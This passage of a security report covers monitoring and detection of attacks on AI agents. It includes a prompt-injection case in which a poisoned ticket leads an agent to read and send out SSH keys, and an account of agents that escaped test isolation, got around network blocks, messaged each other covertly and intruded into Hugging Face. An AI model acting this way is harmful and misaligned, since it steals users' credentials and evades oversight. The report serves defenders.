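Engineers mostly use traces to find slow or faulty requests, and they often keep only a sample to save money. If a company keeps one trace in 100 at random, it will discard the traces of about 99% of single-request attacks. A security team that wants to rely on traces needs all of them, or at least all that include a tool call.

### The ticket summary, step by step

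The earlier example from Li and colleagues shows how the records fit together. A user asks for a ticket summary, and the agent reads SSH keys and makes a web request. Li and colleagues don't say why the agent did this, but a separate test of theirs provides a plausible cause. They reproduced AgentFlayer, an attack published by the security company Zenity. In that test, an email automatically created a Jira ticket with hidden instructions. When a user's Cursor agent fetched the ticket, the instructions led it to read local configuration files and send out credentials.

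If the same thing happened in the SSH example, the two main records on the laptop would contain roughly this:

| Step | Endpoint sensor | Session record |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary | Nothing | The request |
| The agent fetches the ticket | A connection to Jira or to a tool server | The tool call and the ticket's text, including the hidden instructions |
| The agent reads the SSH keys | Perhaps a file read by the agent or a program beneath it | The tool call, the file's path and probably the key itself |
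| The agent makes a web request | The process, the destination and the time | The tool call, with the address and the data |
| The agent replies to the user | Nothing | The summary |

An alert based only on the sensor's records would produce many false alarms, because developers routinely use SSH keys to send code to a repository. The analyst needs to read the request in the session record to see that this use was out of place.

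The session record can also mislead if the tool server is malicious. Suppose the code of the tool that fetches the ticket also reads the keys and sends them elsewhere. The session record would contain only a request for a summary, an ordinary call to fetch a ticket, and the ticket. It would not show the theft, because the agent never asked for the keys. The sensor could still show that the tool server connected to an unfamiliar address. Because a call's name doesn't prove what the tool did, Uber's detector can look up the tool's source code.

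When an agent runs a script, the session record might likewise show only that the agent ran the project's tests, while the sensor lists the 30 processes that the tests started. If one of them was an attacker's program, its name and connections would appear only in the sensor's records.

An analyst needs a way to match sensor events to session records. Sensors identify a process by its process ID, while a session record may have only a time and the text of a command. Matching on time and text works well for an unusual command but badly when a developer has three agents running the same tests, so a collector should also store the process ID if it can.

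### One account for many people

On the invented company's shared tool servers, every query reaches the orders database through one *service account*, an account that belongs to a program. The database log would show that this account read 40,000 customer records at 02:14, but any of the 300 laptops could have made the request. If the tool server logs only tool names and 12 laptops called the query tool in that minute, the analyst can only narrow the source to those 12.

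Web applications that use shared database accounts have had this weakness for decades, but a typical one makes users sign in and can log the user's name with each request. A tool server without authentication has no name to log, and even one with authentication may identify only the agent. On a laptop, the developer and the agent also share an account, so the system log doesn't show which of them ran a command. The process tree often does, if a sensor has recorded it.

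Some systems mix up users even earlier, when one application serves several people and lets their sessions share the same context. Shen and colleagues list this as a threat. A session record could then contain one person's question and another person's data, with no reliable way to tell which request led to which action.

The best fix is for the tool server to act with the user's permissions, using a short-lived credential that names both the user and the agent. The database log would then name the user, and the database could refuse to return records the user isn't allowed to read. If an old system supports only one account, the tool server can at least log the user and a request ID with each query.

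A request ID makes it easier to join records from different logs but doesn't prove who sent the request. In NVIDIA's Dynamo, the ID comes from a header that the caller can supply, so an intruder could leave it out or copy someone else's. The ID is much more trustworthy if a gateway checks the user's identity and then assigns a new request ID.

### Who can change the records

A coding agent writes its session files with the user's permissions, so an intruder who controls the user's account or the agent can usually edit or delete them. In the example, the intruder could remove the ticket's hidden instructions from the session file, which would make the agent appear to have read the SSH keys for no reason, or replace the user's request with one that makes the theft look authorised.

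A web server's logs are better protected. On a typical Linux installation of Apache, the administrator account owns the access log, while the processes that answer requests run under an account with fewer privileges. An intruder who takes over one of those processes can add misleading lines by sending requests, but usually can't rewrite the old ones. If the intruder becomes administrator, the local log is no longer reliable, but the SIEM already has its copy.

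It is therefore very important to copy sessions off the machine quickly. Uber's collector runs once an hour, so an intruder could have up to an hour to change a session before it is copied. Each run takes an average of 0.182 seconds. If that stayed the same, running the collector every five minutes would take about 52 seconds a day and cut the longest gap from an hour to five minutes. The central system should also keep every version it receives, or the next run could replace a true record with an edited one.

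If the agent digitally signs its own session file, an intruder who controls the agent can sign a false one. A signature is useful after the copy has left the laptop, when it can show that nobody changed the stored record.

The start-up settings of AI software should have the same protection as the logs. vLLM's *Logging Configuration* describes settings that redirect, filter or turn off the log. Operators have legitimate uses for each of them, such as leaving out the constant health checks. A security team can save the approved settings and raise an alert when a log suddenly stops. If an inference machine's GPUs are busy but its access log has been empty for an hour, either the forwarding has broken or someone has changed the settings.

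Keeping central copies of session records creates another risk, because the copies can expose sensitive data. A web server's access log rarely contains a customer's full order history, but a session record may contain one, along with a working SSH key. Li and colleagues say that Uber removes secrets from the stored records where it can and gives only security staff access to them. Analysts lose very little when a key's text is removed, because they can still tell from the file's path which key to replace.

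### Collecting at the endpoint or at a gateway

Li and colleagues concede that a gateway would be easier to build than their collector on the laptop, but they object that gateways miss context. The objection is fair for a gateway between agents and tool servers, which could record the agent's web request but not the user's request for a ticket summary.

A gateway between agents and the model receives much more, because the resent conversation contains the user's question, the model's tool requests and the results, even if the tool server used stdio. In the ticket example, the agent would send the ticket to the model through the gateway. If the gateway stores the full text of requests and answers, it would record both the hidden instructions in the ticket and the model's request for the key file.

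The table compares Uber's way of collecting with a model gateway that does this.

| Situation | Collector on the laptop | Model gateway |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls a stdio tool | Gets the call and the result | Gets the model's request for the call, and the result in the next prompt |
| A tool server does more than the agent asked | Misses the extra action | Misses the extra action |
| Someone installs a malicious package or tool server | Lists packages and tool-server settings | Usually misses it |
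| An employee writes an agent | Misses it unless the agent keeps a file in a known format | Gets its prompts if it uses the company's model address |
| An agent uses a model on the same laptop | Gets the session if it supports that agent | Misses it |
| An intruder redirects the agent to another model | May still get the session | Stops receiving requests |
| An intruder edits the session file | May get only the edited version | Keeps its original copy |

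Neither column replaces the endpoint sensor, the only one of these sources that can show what a tool server did on the laptop if the server misreports its own actions.

The last row of the table is a good reason to use both the session file and the gateway's logs. An intruder on a laptop can change the session file but can't change prompts that the gateway has already stored. If the two copies of a session differ, either the collector is faulty or someone tried to hide something. Protection is best when another team with different administrators runs the gateway, because one stolen account then can't change both copies.

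Unlike a collector that reads files an hour later, a gateway can also block a request before it does harm. Uber found that credentials had often left the company by the time its system raised an alert, so it added *hooks*, a feature that Cursor and Claude Code introduced in late 2025. A hook runs a separate program at a set point in the agent's work, and that program can inspect, change or stop the data. Uber's hook checks each prompt for text that looks like a secret before the agent sends it. Hooks give the laptop some of a gateway's ability to block requests, but someone who controls the laptop may be able to switch them off.

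Li and colleagues suggest adding a field to MCP for the agent to send the user's prompt and its own reasoning with each tool call. This would give a tool gateway the context it lacks. However, a manipulated agent could enter a false purpose in the field, and the tool server's operator would receive prompts that may have nothing to do with the tool. The field would be safer to use with a company's own servers than with those of outside suppliers.

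Gateways also gather sensitive data in one place. LiteLLM's release note for version 1.81.6 describes a log view that shows tool calls and the full contents of requests and answers, which would be very useful to both analysts and intruders. The attack on the LiteLLM package described earlier shows that intruders can also get in through a gateway, so the machine it runs on needs a sensor and central logging as much as the machines it monitors.

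### Where agent hosts have the better record

Suppose a large query reaches the orders database at 23:00. If an ordinary script sent it, the analyst would have the account name and query text, but would probably have to ask the script's owner why it ran. If an agent sent it, she could open the session record and find that a developer had asked for a report on late deliveries, or that the agent had read a strange email two steps earlier.

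Session data from an AI host can save hours in an investigation. In the AgentFlayer test, Li and colleagues used it to reconstruct the chain from the hidden instructions to the outgoing request. They ran the test under controlled conditions, so it doesn't show how often a real investigation will have such a complete record. Even so, a web server's logs would rarely contain enough to reconstruct someone's purpose.

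A logged request may not come from the account's owner. Another program or an intruder may have sent it. The stated purpose can also be false. For example, an employee who wants to steal customer data can ask for a report on late deliveries.

The model's reasoning needs even more caution. Uber collects it, and the reasoning can point an analyst to the sentence in a ticket that seems to have changed the agent's plan. But the model may leave out or misdescribe what affected its choice. An attacker's text can also shape the reasoning, just as the instruction file in NVIDIA's test shaped Codex's summary for reviewers. The log may hold only a summary, because some providers don't return the full reasoning.

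The order of events is better evidence. If the agent opened a key file only after reading the ticket, and no earlier message had mentioned that file, the ticket is a likely cause whatever the reasoning contains. An analyst can test this by rerunning the session with and without the suspicious text, in an isolated environment with fake keys. Each version needs several runs because the same model can act differently on the same prompt. If the agent opens the keys in eight of ten runs with the text and in none of ten without it, the text almost certainly matters. The test requires the same model version, which the provider of a hosted model may have withdrawn.

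## How well can attacks on AI hosts be detected?

In a test by its own developers, Uber's detector found 28 of 42 attacks on agents and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. It did much better than the three rival detectors in the same test. But 260 tasks are too few to rule out an error rate that would produce a hundred false alarms a day at a company with 10,000 daily agent sessions. Researchers have also mostly tested their detectors on attacks they staged themselves, so it is unclear how many real intruders the detectors would catch.

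### Two passes over every session

Uber's system, ADR, analyzes session records that its sensor collects from laptops once an hour. In a quick first pass, a language model reads each session and flags phrases typical of prompt injection, requests for credentials or wider permissions, and steps that are harmless alone but risky together. Li and colleagues designed this pass to forward any doubtful session for further analysis.

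A second model then investigates the flagged sessions. It can choose to read a tool's source code, look up known attack techniques and check company policy. In the earlier ticket summary example, the SSH keys should be enough for the first pass to flag the session. The second model could then check whether the ticket tool's code reads keys, and whether hidden instructions in a ticket match a known attack.

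Before deployment, a separate group of agents generates variants of known attacks and runs them in a sandbox. ADR adds the most useful ones to the threat information. It ranks the variants by *F* = ε × σ × τ^α, where ε is how far the attack gets, σ is how harmless it appears and τ is how much damage it could do. Li and colleagues set α to 1.2, which gives potential damage slightly more weight.

ADR was also tested with parts removed one at a time to measure what each contributes. Without source code, it found 24 of the 42 attacks instead of 28, and the published scores imply about five false alarms instead of none. Threat information helped almost as much. The policy lookup made no real difference, probably because most attacks in the test broke obvious rules.

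Without the first pass, ADR found about 80% of the attacks instead of 67%, with two false alarms. The first pass had therefore dismissed some attacks that the second would have detected, despite its cautious design. Including it reduced the cost per task from 3.1 cents to 2.4 cents, which would save about $70 a day at 10,000 sessions a day if they cost the same as the test tasks. For a company of Uber's size, the analysts' time matters far more than that saving.

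### Ten months at Uber

ADR ran at Uber for more than ten months, growing to cover over 7,200 machines and more than 10,000 sessions a day. All the machines were company MacBooks, so the deployment provides no evidence about shared tool servers or inference machines.

Most of the real problems were exposed credentials. ADR found hundreds of serious cases, in 26 categories, where someone had accidentally shared a credential outside the company's network. Finding them is valuable, but they were not break-ins.

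Analysts classed 34% of ADR's alerts as real problems and 49% as false alarms, which came largely from long sessions on big codebases. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had caused them. A team can manage this mix at 20 alerts a day but not at 500, and the paper doesn't report the daily volume.

The alerts about Uber's testers are encouraging because testers imitate intruders, but they don't provide a detection rate, since nobody reports how many of the testers' sessions ADR missed. ADR also detected the AgentFlayer test described earlier and a staged attack in an internal security competition. Li and colleagues report no case of it catching an outside intruder.

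### The benchmark

Li and colleagues built ADR-Bench, a benchmark of 302 tasks that use 133 tool servers and average 28.5 tool calls each. Some tasks come from older benchmarks, and GPT-4 wrote further harmless ones. The 42 malicious tasks cover 17 attack techniques.

The other three detectors were LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards from Meta; GuardAgent, which checks an agent's actions against written policies; and ALRPHFS, which compares actions with known attack patterns and sends unclear cases to a language model. Li and colleagues also ran all four detectors on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection.

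| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks found, of 42 | ADR-Bench: false alarms, of 260 | AgentDojo: attacks found, of 38 | AgentDojo: false alarms, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

The same team built ADR and ADR-Bench, which is a good reason to doubt the size of ADR's lead. ADR's threat information follows the same list of 17 techniques as the benchmark, so ADR had guidance on every kind of attack in the test. The other systems relied on more general patterns and policies. Li and colleagues also ran LlamaFirewall with its default thresholds, and adjusting them might reduce false alarms.

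AgentDojo is a fairer test because other researchers made it. But Li and colleagues rerun both benchmarks before they change ADR's prompts or models, so AgentDojo isn't entirely unseen either. LlamaFirewall detected nearly every attack on AgentDojo and fewer than a fifth on ADR-Bench, so the detection rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

ADR's own detection rate is also uncertain because the test included only 42 attacks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 80%. ADR found all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of five in which an agent abused permissions it already had. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the weakness is plausible because the agent is allowed to take each action in such an attack. This kind of attack matters on shared tool servers because they often have more authority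 than they need.

### What zero false alarms can hide

If a detector raises no false alarms in 260 harmless sessions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.15%, at 95% confidence. A detector with that rate would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 260 (0.9885²⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 10,000 harmless sessions a day, it would raise about 115 false alarms daily. LlamaFirewall wrongly flagged 40 of 260 sessions, a rate that would produce about 1,540 false alarms a day.

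If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing 115 false alarms a day takes about 19 hours, which is more than two people's work. The 1,540 would take 32 people.

Real attacks are also much rarer than in the benchmark, where 14% of the tasks were malicious. If a share π of sessions are attacks and the detector finds a share *r* of them, then the share of alerts that are real is

*r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

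Suppose one session in 1,000 is an attack, which is probably far more than most companies see. With *r* at 67% and *f* at 1.15%, only about 5% of alerts would be real attacks. ADR would find roughly seven of the day's ten attacks, and analysts would have to pick them out from 115 false alarms.

All of this assumes that the benchmark's tasks resemble live sessions. Uber's false alarms came largely from sessions on big codebases. If such sessions are more common in live use than in the benchmark, the live false alarm rate could be higher than the benchmark's.

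But Uber's own results suggest that the live rate is well below the upper limit. In ten months, ADR found hundreds of credential exposures, the most common kind of real problem. If there were about 1,000 real problems in total, the shares above imply some 1,400 false alarms, or about five a day. The 1,000 is a guess and may be too low, because Li and colleagues also write that analysts soon had more credential alerts than they could review by hand.

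### An hourly sensor and a five-minute attack

ADR collects data hourly, so a five-minute attack will usually be over before ADR has any record of it. If the attack starts at a random time, the chance that a collection falls within those five minutes is one in twelve, and the average wait for the next collection is 30 minutes. ADR's analysis averaged only 18.5 seconds per task in the benchmark, so nearly all of the delay comes from the collection schedule.

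Collecting data more often would help an analyst remove a malicious tool server before the intruder makes much use of it, but it may not stop an agent from sending out a key, which can take only a second.

Uber's hook for blocking secrets in prompts avoids this delay by using text patterns and a measure of randomness instead of a language model. It flagged 212 different credentials in hundreds of thousands of sessions, and 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. This figure doesn't measure how many secrets the hook missed. Li and colleagues found that such simple checks fail when the detector has to understand what a tool does.

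Hooks can also provide a faster record. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company, which sells a SIEM and an endpoint sensor, had Cursor run a 280-line script to record each tool call on its developers' laptops. Since a rollout in May, the script has collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. Elastic's analysts can now search for every machine where an agent read a certain kind of key file last week. The script only records the calls, so someone still has to write rules to find attacks among them.

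### Why tool names are not enough

Logging only tool names is cheaper and less sensitive than logging full requests and results, but it is much less useful for detection. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on sessions from public research datasets, first with only metadata such as tool names and lengths, and then with the text of the calls and results.

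Zavrak scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On the main dataset, a detector using metadata scored 0.64, and the same type of detector using the text scored 0.92. The attacks mostly changed a file path or falsified a result, while the agent called the same tools as usual. A gateway that logs only the tool name from MCP's request headers would therefore allow weak detection at best.

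The best detector using the text scored 0.975. It found 93% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones, or about 710 in every 10,000. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the highest-scoring detector found 61% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless ones. Small changes were especially hard to find. One detector found 21 of the 57 cases in which an attacker had altered only the input to a tool.

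These scores may still be too high. The main dataset's attacks all involved one language model, whereas its harmless sessions came from eight, so a detector could partly be recognising that model's writing style. Zavrak acknowledges this and also points out that if the same tasks appear in both the training and test data, a detector can learn which tools belong to which task instead of how to recognise attacks. With metadata alone, this overlap raised the score from 0.64 to 0.90. Buyers should ask sellers whether the test used tasks that were absent from the training data.

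### Tracing actions through the kernel

Some researchers combine session content with the operating system's records. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentSight* that existing tools are "effectively blind" to an agent that has turned from a harmless task to a malicious one. Like Li and colleagues, they object that a system monitor doesn't record the request behind an action, and they add that a monitor inside the agent's software may record only that a command succeeded.

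AgentSight uses eBPF to read the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption and after decryption, and to record processes, files and connections. It links a system event to a model's answer if the event comes from a process descended from the agent, if it follows the answer within a fraction of a second, or if it contains a file name or address from the answer. A second language model then evaluates the combined record.

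In the security test, a README file led an agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the task. The test covered only one staged attack and did not measure false alarms.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AgentSight can lose track of a delayed attack. In the paper's example, a compromised agent writes a script and schedules it to run every hour. The system's scheduler starts the script long after the agent has exited, so the new process doesn't descend from the agent and falls outside AgentSight's time window.

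AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and attaches that label to any file the agent then writes. Any other process that opens or runs the file also receives the label. In the paper's two tests, the labels linked a scheduled script to the original request and a poisoned AGENTS.md to a later session in which the agent followed it. An analyst would otherwise struggle to connect either form of persistence to its source.

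Labels can also spread too far, so that much of the activity on a machine seems to come from one prompt. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses true ones.

The tool in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks only processes and ordinary files. It can show that a file came from an agent, but it doesn't recover the user's request. A version for kernels that lack some newer eBPF features could help on GPU nodes whose owners avoid kernel updates. Cui, Gu and colleagues assume that the intruder doesn't control the kernel.

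| Tool described by | Links an action to | Follows a file to a later, unrelated process? | Added running time | Security test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | The model's answer | No | 0.4–4.9% | One staged prompt injection |
| Bao and colleagues | The exchange with the model | Yes | 4.5–8.0% | Two staged attacks |
| Cui and colleagues | The agent | Yes | 0.2–3.5% | One controlled scenario |

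The first two teams measured the added time on developer tasks with Claude Code, so their figures are a poor guide to the overhead on a busy GPU node.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) applies a similar idea to the tool calls within one session. It draws a graph with an arrow from each value's source to the call that used the value. In the ticket example, if the web address in the agent's last request came from the ticket, an arrow would run from the ticket to that request, with one untrusted step between the user and the address. If the ticket had sent the agent to a web page that supplied the address, there would be two untrusted steps. The graph treats a value with no known source as hostile. Tracking sources this way would let a detector distinguish an address the user typed from one a stranger put in a ticket, even if both requests look the same to an endpoint sensor.

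### Are ordinary sensors blind to agents?

An agent's harmful actions still create processes, files and connections, so "blind" is too strong a word for ordinary sensors. In Zheng and colleagues' own test, the agent had to read a file and contact an outside server, and an ordinary sensor can record both.

In a July 2026 case, Elastic investigated a Mac on which programs started by Claude Code had logged in to a web application through a public tunnel, a service that gives a program on a laptop an address outsiders can reach. The programs then opened another tunnel and installed background jobs to keep it running after a restart. Ordinary endpoint data was enough to trigger several of Elastic's existing detection rules, including one for persistence set up by an AI tool. In a separate case, endpoint controls blocked a Cursor agent that tried to extract passwords from a Mac's keychain.

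The sensor didn't show why any of this had happened. An intruder could have been setting up remote access, or the developer could have asked Claude Code to make a dashboard available from home. Elastic reports that the evidence fit both explanations, and it never confirmed an attack. The developer's prompts would probably have shown which explanation was right. Ordinary sensors can detect many of the outcomes that matter, but an analyst often needs the session record to tell an attack from a careless request.

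Elastic advises analysts not to close such alerts just because a trusted agent started the process. This advice is sensible for tunnels and new background jobs, which are dangerous even when a developer wanted them. It would be less useful if applied to every command an agent runs, since agents start shells and check code all day.

Elastic has published several rules that work on this kind of data:

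- Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* looks for unexpected changes to an agent's settings, such as a new tool server. It runs every five minutes, so it can raise an alert long before an hourly session sensor.
- Elastic's *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* looks for agents that build new programs. It accepts data from several sensors, including Sysmon and Microsoft Defender.
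- Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* covers agents and programs that run models locally, such as Ollama and LM Studio.

A fourth rule, from Elastic (2026), marks an existing endpoint alert as critical if a known AI assistant, or a process the assistant started directly, caused the alert. This helps only if such alerts are rare. On the Mac from July, alerts had been arriving for days, and many probably came from normal work.

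The rules come with severity ratings but not false-alarm rates, so a company has to measure false alarms on its own machines. The last three rules recognise AI software by its process name, so they could miss a home-made agent, which may run under the name of an ordinary interpreter, as Canale and Soulis showed. General rules for tunnels and persistence would still apply to such an agent.

### Tool servers and inference machines

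Detection rules for web servers should also catch many attacks on shared tool servers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *MCPGuard* that tool servers can have common web flaws such as command injection, where an intruder's input runs as a command. Malicious tool descriptions are harder to detect, because a changed hash doesn't show whether the new text would mislead a model. Wang and colleagues describe scanners that search descriptions for suspicious instructions. One of them, MCP-Scan, checks an agent's settings and can also monitor its MCP traffic.

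Inference machines may be easier to monitor than agent hosts because their normal activity is less varied. A coding agent starts shells all day, but a model server rarely needs to, so an alert on shell launches should raise far fewer false alarms on the server. The server's normal connections are also easier to list.

A rule in detection.fyi, a public catalogue of detection rules, looks for Ollama servers that accept connections from external addresses. It would find a machine that someone has accidentally opened to the internet. At the invented company, it probably wouldn't detect an intruder who reached an inference machine from a colleague's laptop, because that connection is internal. The team would need a second rule that flags connections from laptops with no reason to contact the machine.

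Network volume could reveal the theft of a large model. A model with 70 billion parameters is about 140 GB if each parameter uses two bytes. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 KB of text, so copying the model would send out as much data as 35 million such answers. Flow records should make that obvious if the destination is outside the cluster. Within the cluster, machines that share a model already exchange large amounts of data, so volume alone would be a poor signal.

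GPU activity is more ambiguous. Even a busy GPU with no matching request or scheduled job could mean that someone is stealing computing time or that a colleague is running a test.

A company that runs its own models can also use detectors that need access to the model's internals. Zavrak cites MindGuard, which examines which parts of a prompt influenced the model's choice of tool and had a reported average precision of 94% to 99% on poisoned tools. Such a detector wouldn't work with a hosted model whose provider doesn't share those internals.

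## What did monitoring catch and miss in the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolation and reached systems inside and outside the company, including the production servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Security tools at both companies raised alerts. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier but let the tests continue, and Hugging Face's team gave its alerts too low a priority during the intrusion.

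OpenAI's machines were agent hosts. At Hugging Face, the agents first entered machines that process datasets and don't run agents, so the Hugging Face half of the case is closer to an ordinary server intrusion by an unusually fast intruder.

### The detection timeline

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident. All times are in UTC.

| Date | Event | What the defenders did or knew |
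|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Agents begin a new round of activity against OpenAI's internal infrastructure | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production machine first discloses internal data | Hugging Face's tools produce signals during the intrusion |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action of the intrusion | Hugging Face has cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | It doesn't know whose model was responsible |
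| 19 July, 12:03 | An OpenAI tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related API calls | Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials | The companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |

The companies linked their investigations on 20 July through a routine request. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's responders had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion into its own systems. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, along with an outside account that the agents had used to store files.

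OpenAI had already been in touch a few days earlier, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

People can get very different figures for how long detection took, depending on which two events they choose:

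| From | To | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New internal activity at OpenAI, 9 July | Alert, 19 July | About 10 days | How long this round ran before an alert |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | First tests stopped, the same day | 5 hours 34 minutes | How long OpenAI took to start containing it |
| First data from Hugging Face production, 11 July | Last recovered action, 13 July | About 58 hours | How long the agents were active inside Hugging Face |
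| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | Link between the cases, 20 July | About 4 days | How long it took to match the two companies' evidence |
| First data from Hugging Face production, 11 July | Link between the cases, 20 July | About 9 days | How long it took to identify the intruder |

The ten-day figure favors OpenAI because agents had already taken administrator control of an internal server on 26 June. The alert of 19 July came more than three weeks after that, although OpenAI had received other alerts in between.

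OpenAI reports no alert about the attack on Hugging Face, so none of these intervals measures how long its monitoring took to detect it. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the agents had lost access to Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, the company might have taken longer to learn that its models were responsible.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites a Reuters report that the attacker went unidentified for about a week. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't say which. The dates OpenAI later gave support the reported delay of about a week, since the intrusion was linked to OpenAI's agent seven days after it ended.

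### The earlier warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's investigators later found that agents had first written a file on 20 April to an internal package server that supplied software to the tests. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another on the server. Around 26 May, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI began shutting the tests down, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

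On 27 June, only a day after the agents gained administrator control, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find out which ones respond. The responders correctly traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks for AI models, and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

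OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. The nature of the test may be part of the reason, because an agent meant to find and exploit flaws will produce records that look like an attack even when it stays within its limits. The responders had to judge whether this agent had gone beyond its assigned targets, and a port sweep alone isn't enough to tell.

The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package server. Responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised add-ons that could run commands, and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, built a replacement and reported the software flaw to its developer. These steps dealt thoroughly with the compromised server, but OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again just after midnight on the 8th.

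OpenAI's responders had treated the problem mainly as a flaw in the server and fixed that flaw, but the agents still had the same tasks and the same tendency to look for a way around restrictions. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the message board at the time and didn't appreciate how significant the messages were. The responders had identified the board on 27 June, so the information had not reached the people who could have kept the tests closed.

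OpenAI mentions no alert for two smaller signs. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet, and the agent then found another way. A blocked connection is much more significant in a test that is meant to be isolated than on an office laptop, where it is often a mistake.

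### What Hugging Face detected

Hugging Face's anomaly detection uses a language model to separate likely attacks from routine noise in security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this system first flagged the intrusion by correlating several signals. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July, two days after the agents got in.

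Hugging Face responded late because it did not give the alerts enough priority. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's later report by the Italian security company noze, explains that several tools had produced alerts, including the SIEM and a tool that analyses running programs, but no one connected them while the attack was in progress. The correlation that Hugging Face praises in its first account worked too late to stop the agents from copying private code and credentials.

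Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The agents entered on a Saturday, and the wording suggests that weekend alerts hadn't been reaching anyone quickly enough, though Hugging Face doesn't say so directly.

The company also blames the volume of events. Its staff had to connect thousands of minor events across several systems while the agents kept trying new paths, according to passages reposted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Most attempts failed, which hid the few that worked.

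This better explains why the investigation was hard than why the alert was missed. An intruder who takes thousands of actions gives the defender many chances to detect the intrusion. If 1,000 actions touched monitored systems and each had a 0.5% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of at least one alert would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The real chance would be lower if one blind spot hid many similar actions. Hugging Face did get alerts, but it needed a way to recognise that a group of minor alerts together amounted to a serious one.

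### Where the 17,600 actions came from

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* puts the number of reconstructed actions at 17,613. Most of the evidence came from a machine that Hugging Face didn't own. The agents had taken over a test environment belonging to another company's customer and used it as a base. In a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face explains that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base while fighting the intrusion. It then matched those logs with its own records from the dataset machines, containers and API.

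The logs from the base resembled a session record of the intruder's work, which victims rarely get because intruders normally keep such records on machines the victim can't reach. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much Hugging Face's own logs contained. By noze's daily counts, 4,914 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and another 7,677 (44% of the total) took place on Saturday 11 July.

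Some of the evidence was also unreadable at first because the agents had compressed and scrambled much of what they sent. A simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face found the rest after working out how to decode the traffic. A SIEM rule that searched those logs for passwords or keys would also have missed most of the secrets, even with every message logged.

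Hugging Face used language models for this work as well, and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models hosted by their providers, whose safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to running GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

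Even with all this evidence, it was hard to tell which machines were clean. The SANS Institute's page for *SEC536*, a course on attacking AI systems, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because staff couldn't distinguish scattered benchmark code from real rootkits, tools that hide an intruder's presence.

Some outside evidence supports one part of the reconstruction. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a security vendor, describes 510 files the vendor recovered from two public repositories that the agents had used for storage. The agents uploaded the files over about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. The vendor found the repositories during the incident, so a third organisation held records of the intrusion.

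### Elastic's list of rules

After the intrusion, Elastic matched each stage to detection rules it already offered customers. It recommends watching for four kinds of outcome. For each kind, the table gives one Elastic rule and a difficulty that the Hugging Face case presents.

| Outcome | Example of an Elastic rule | Difficulty in this case |
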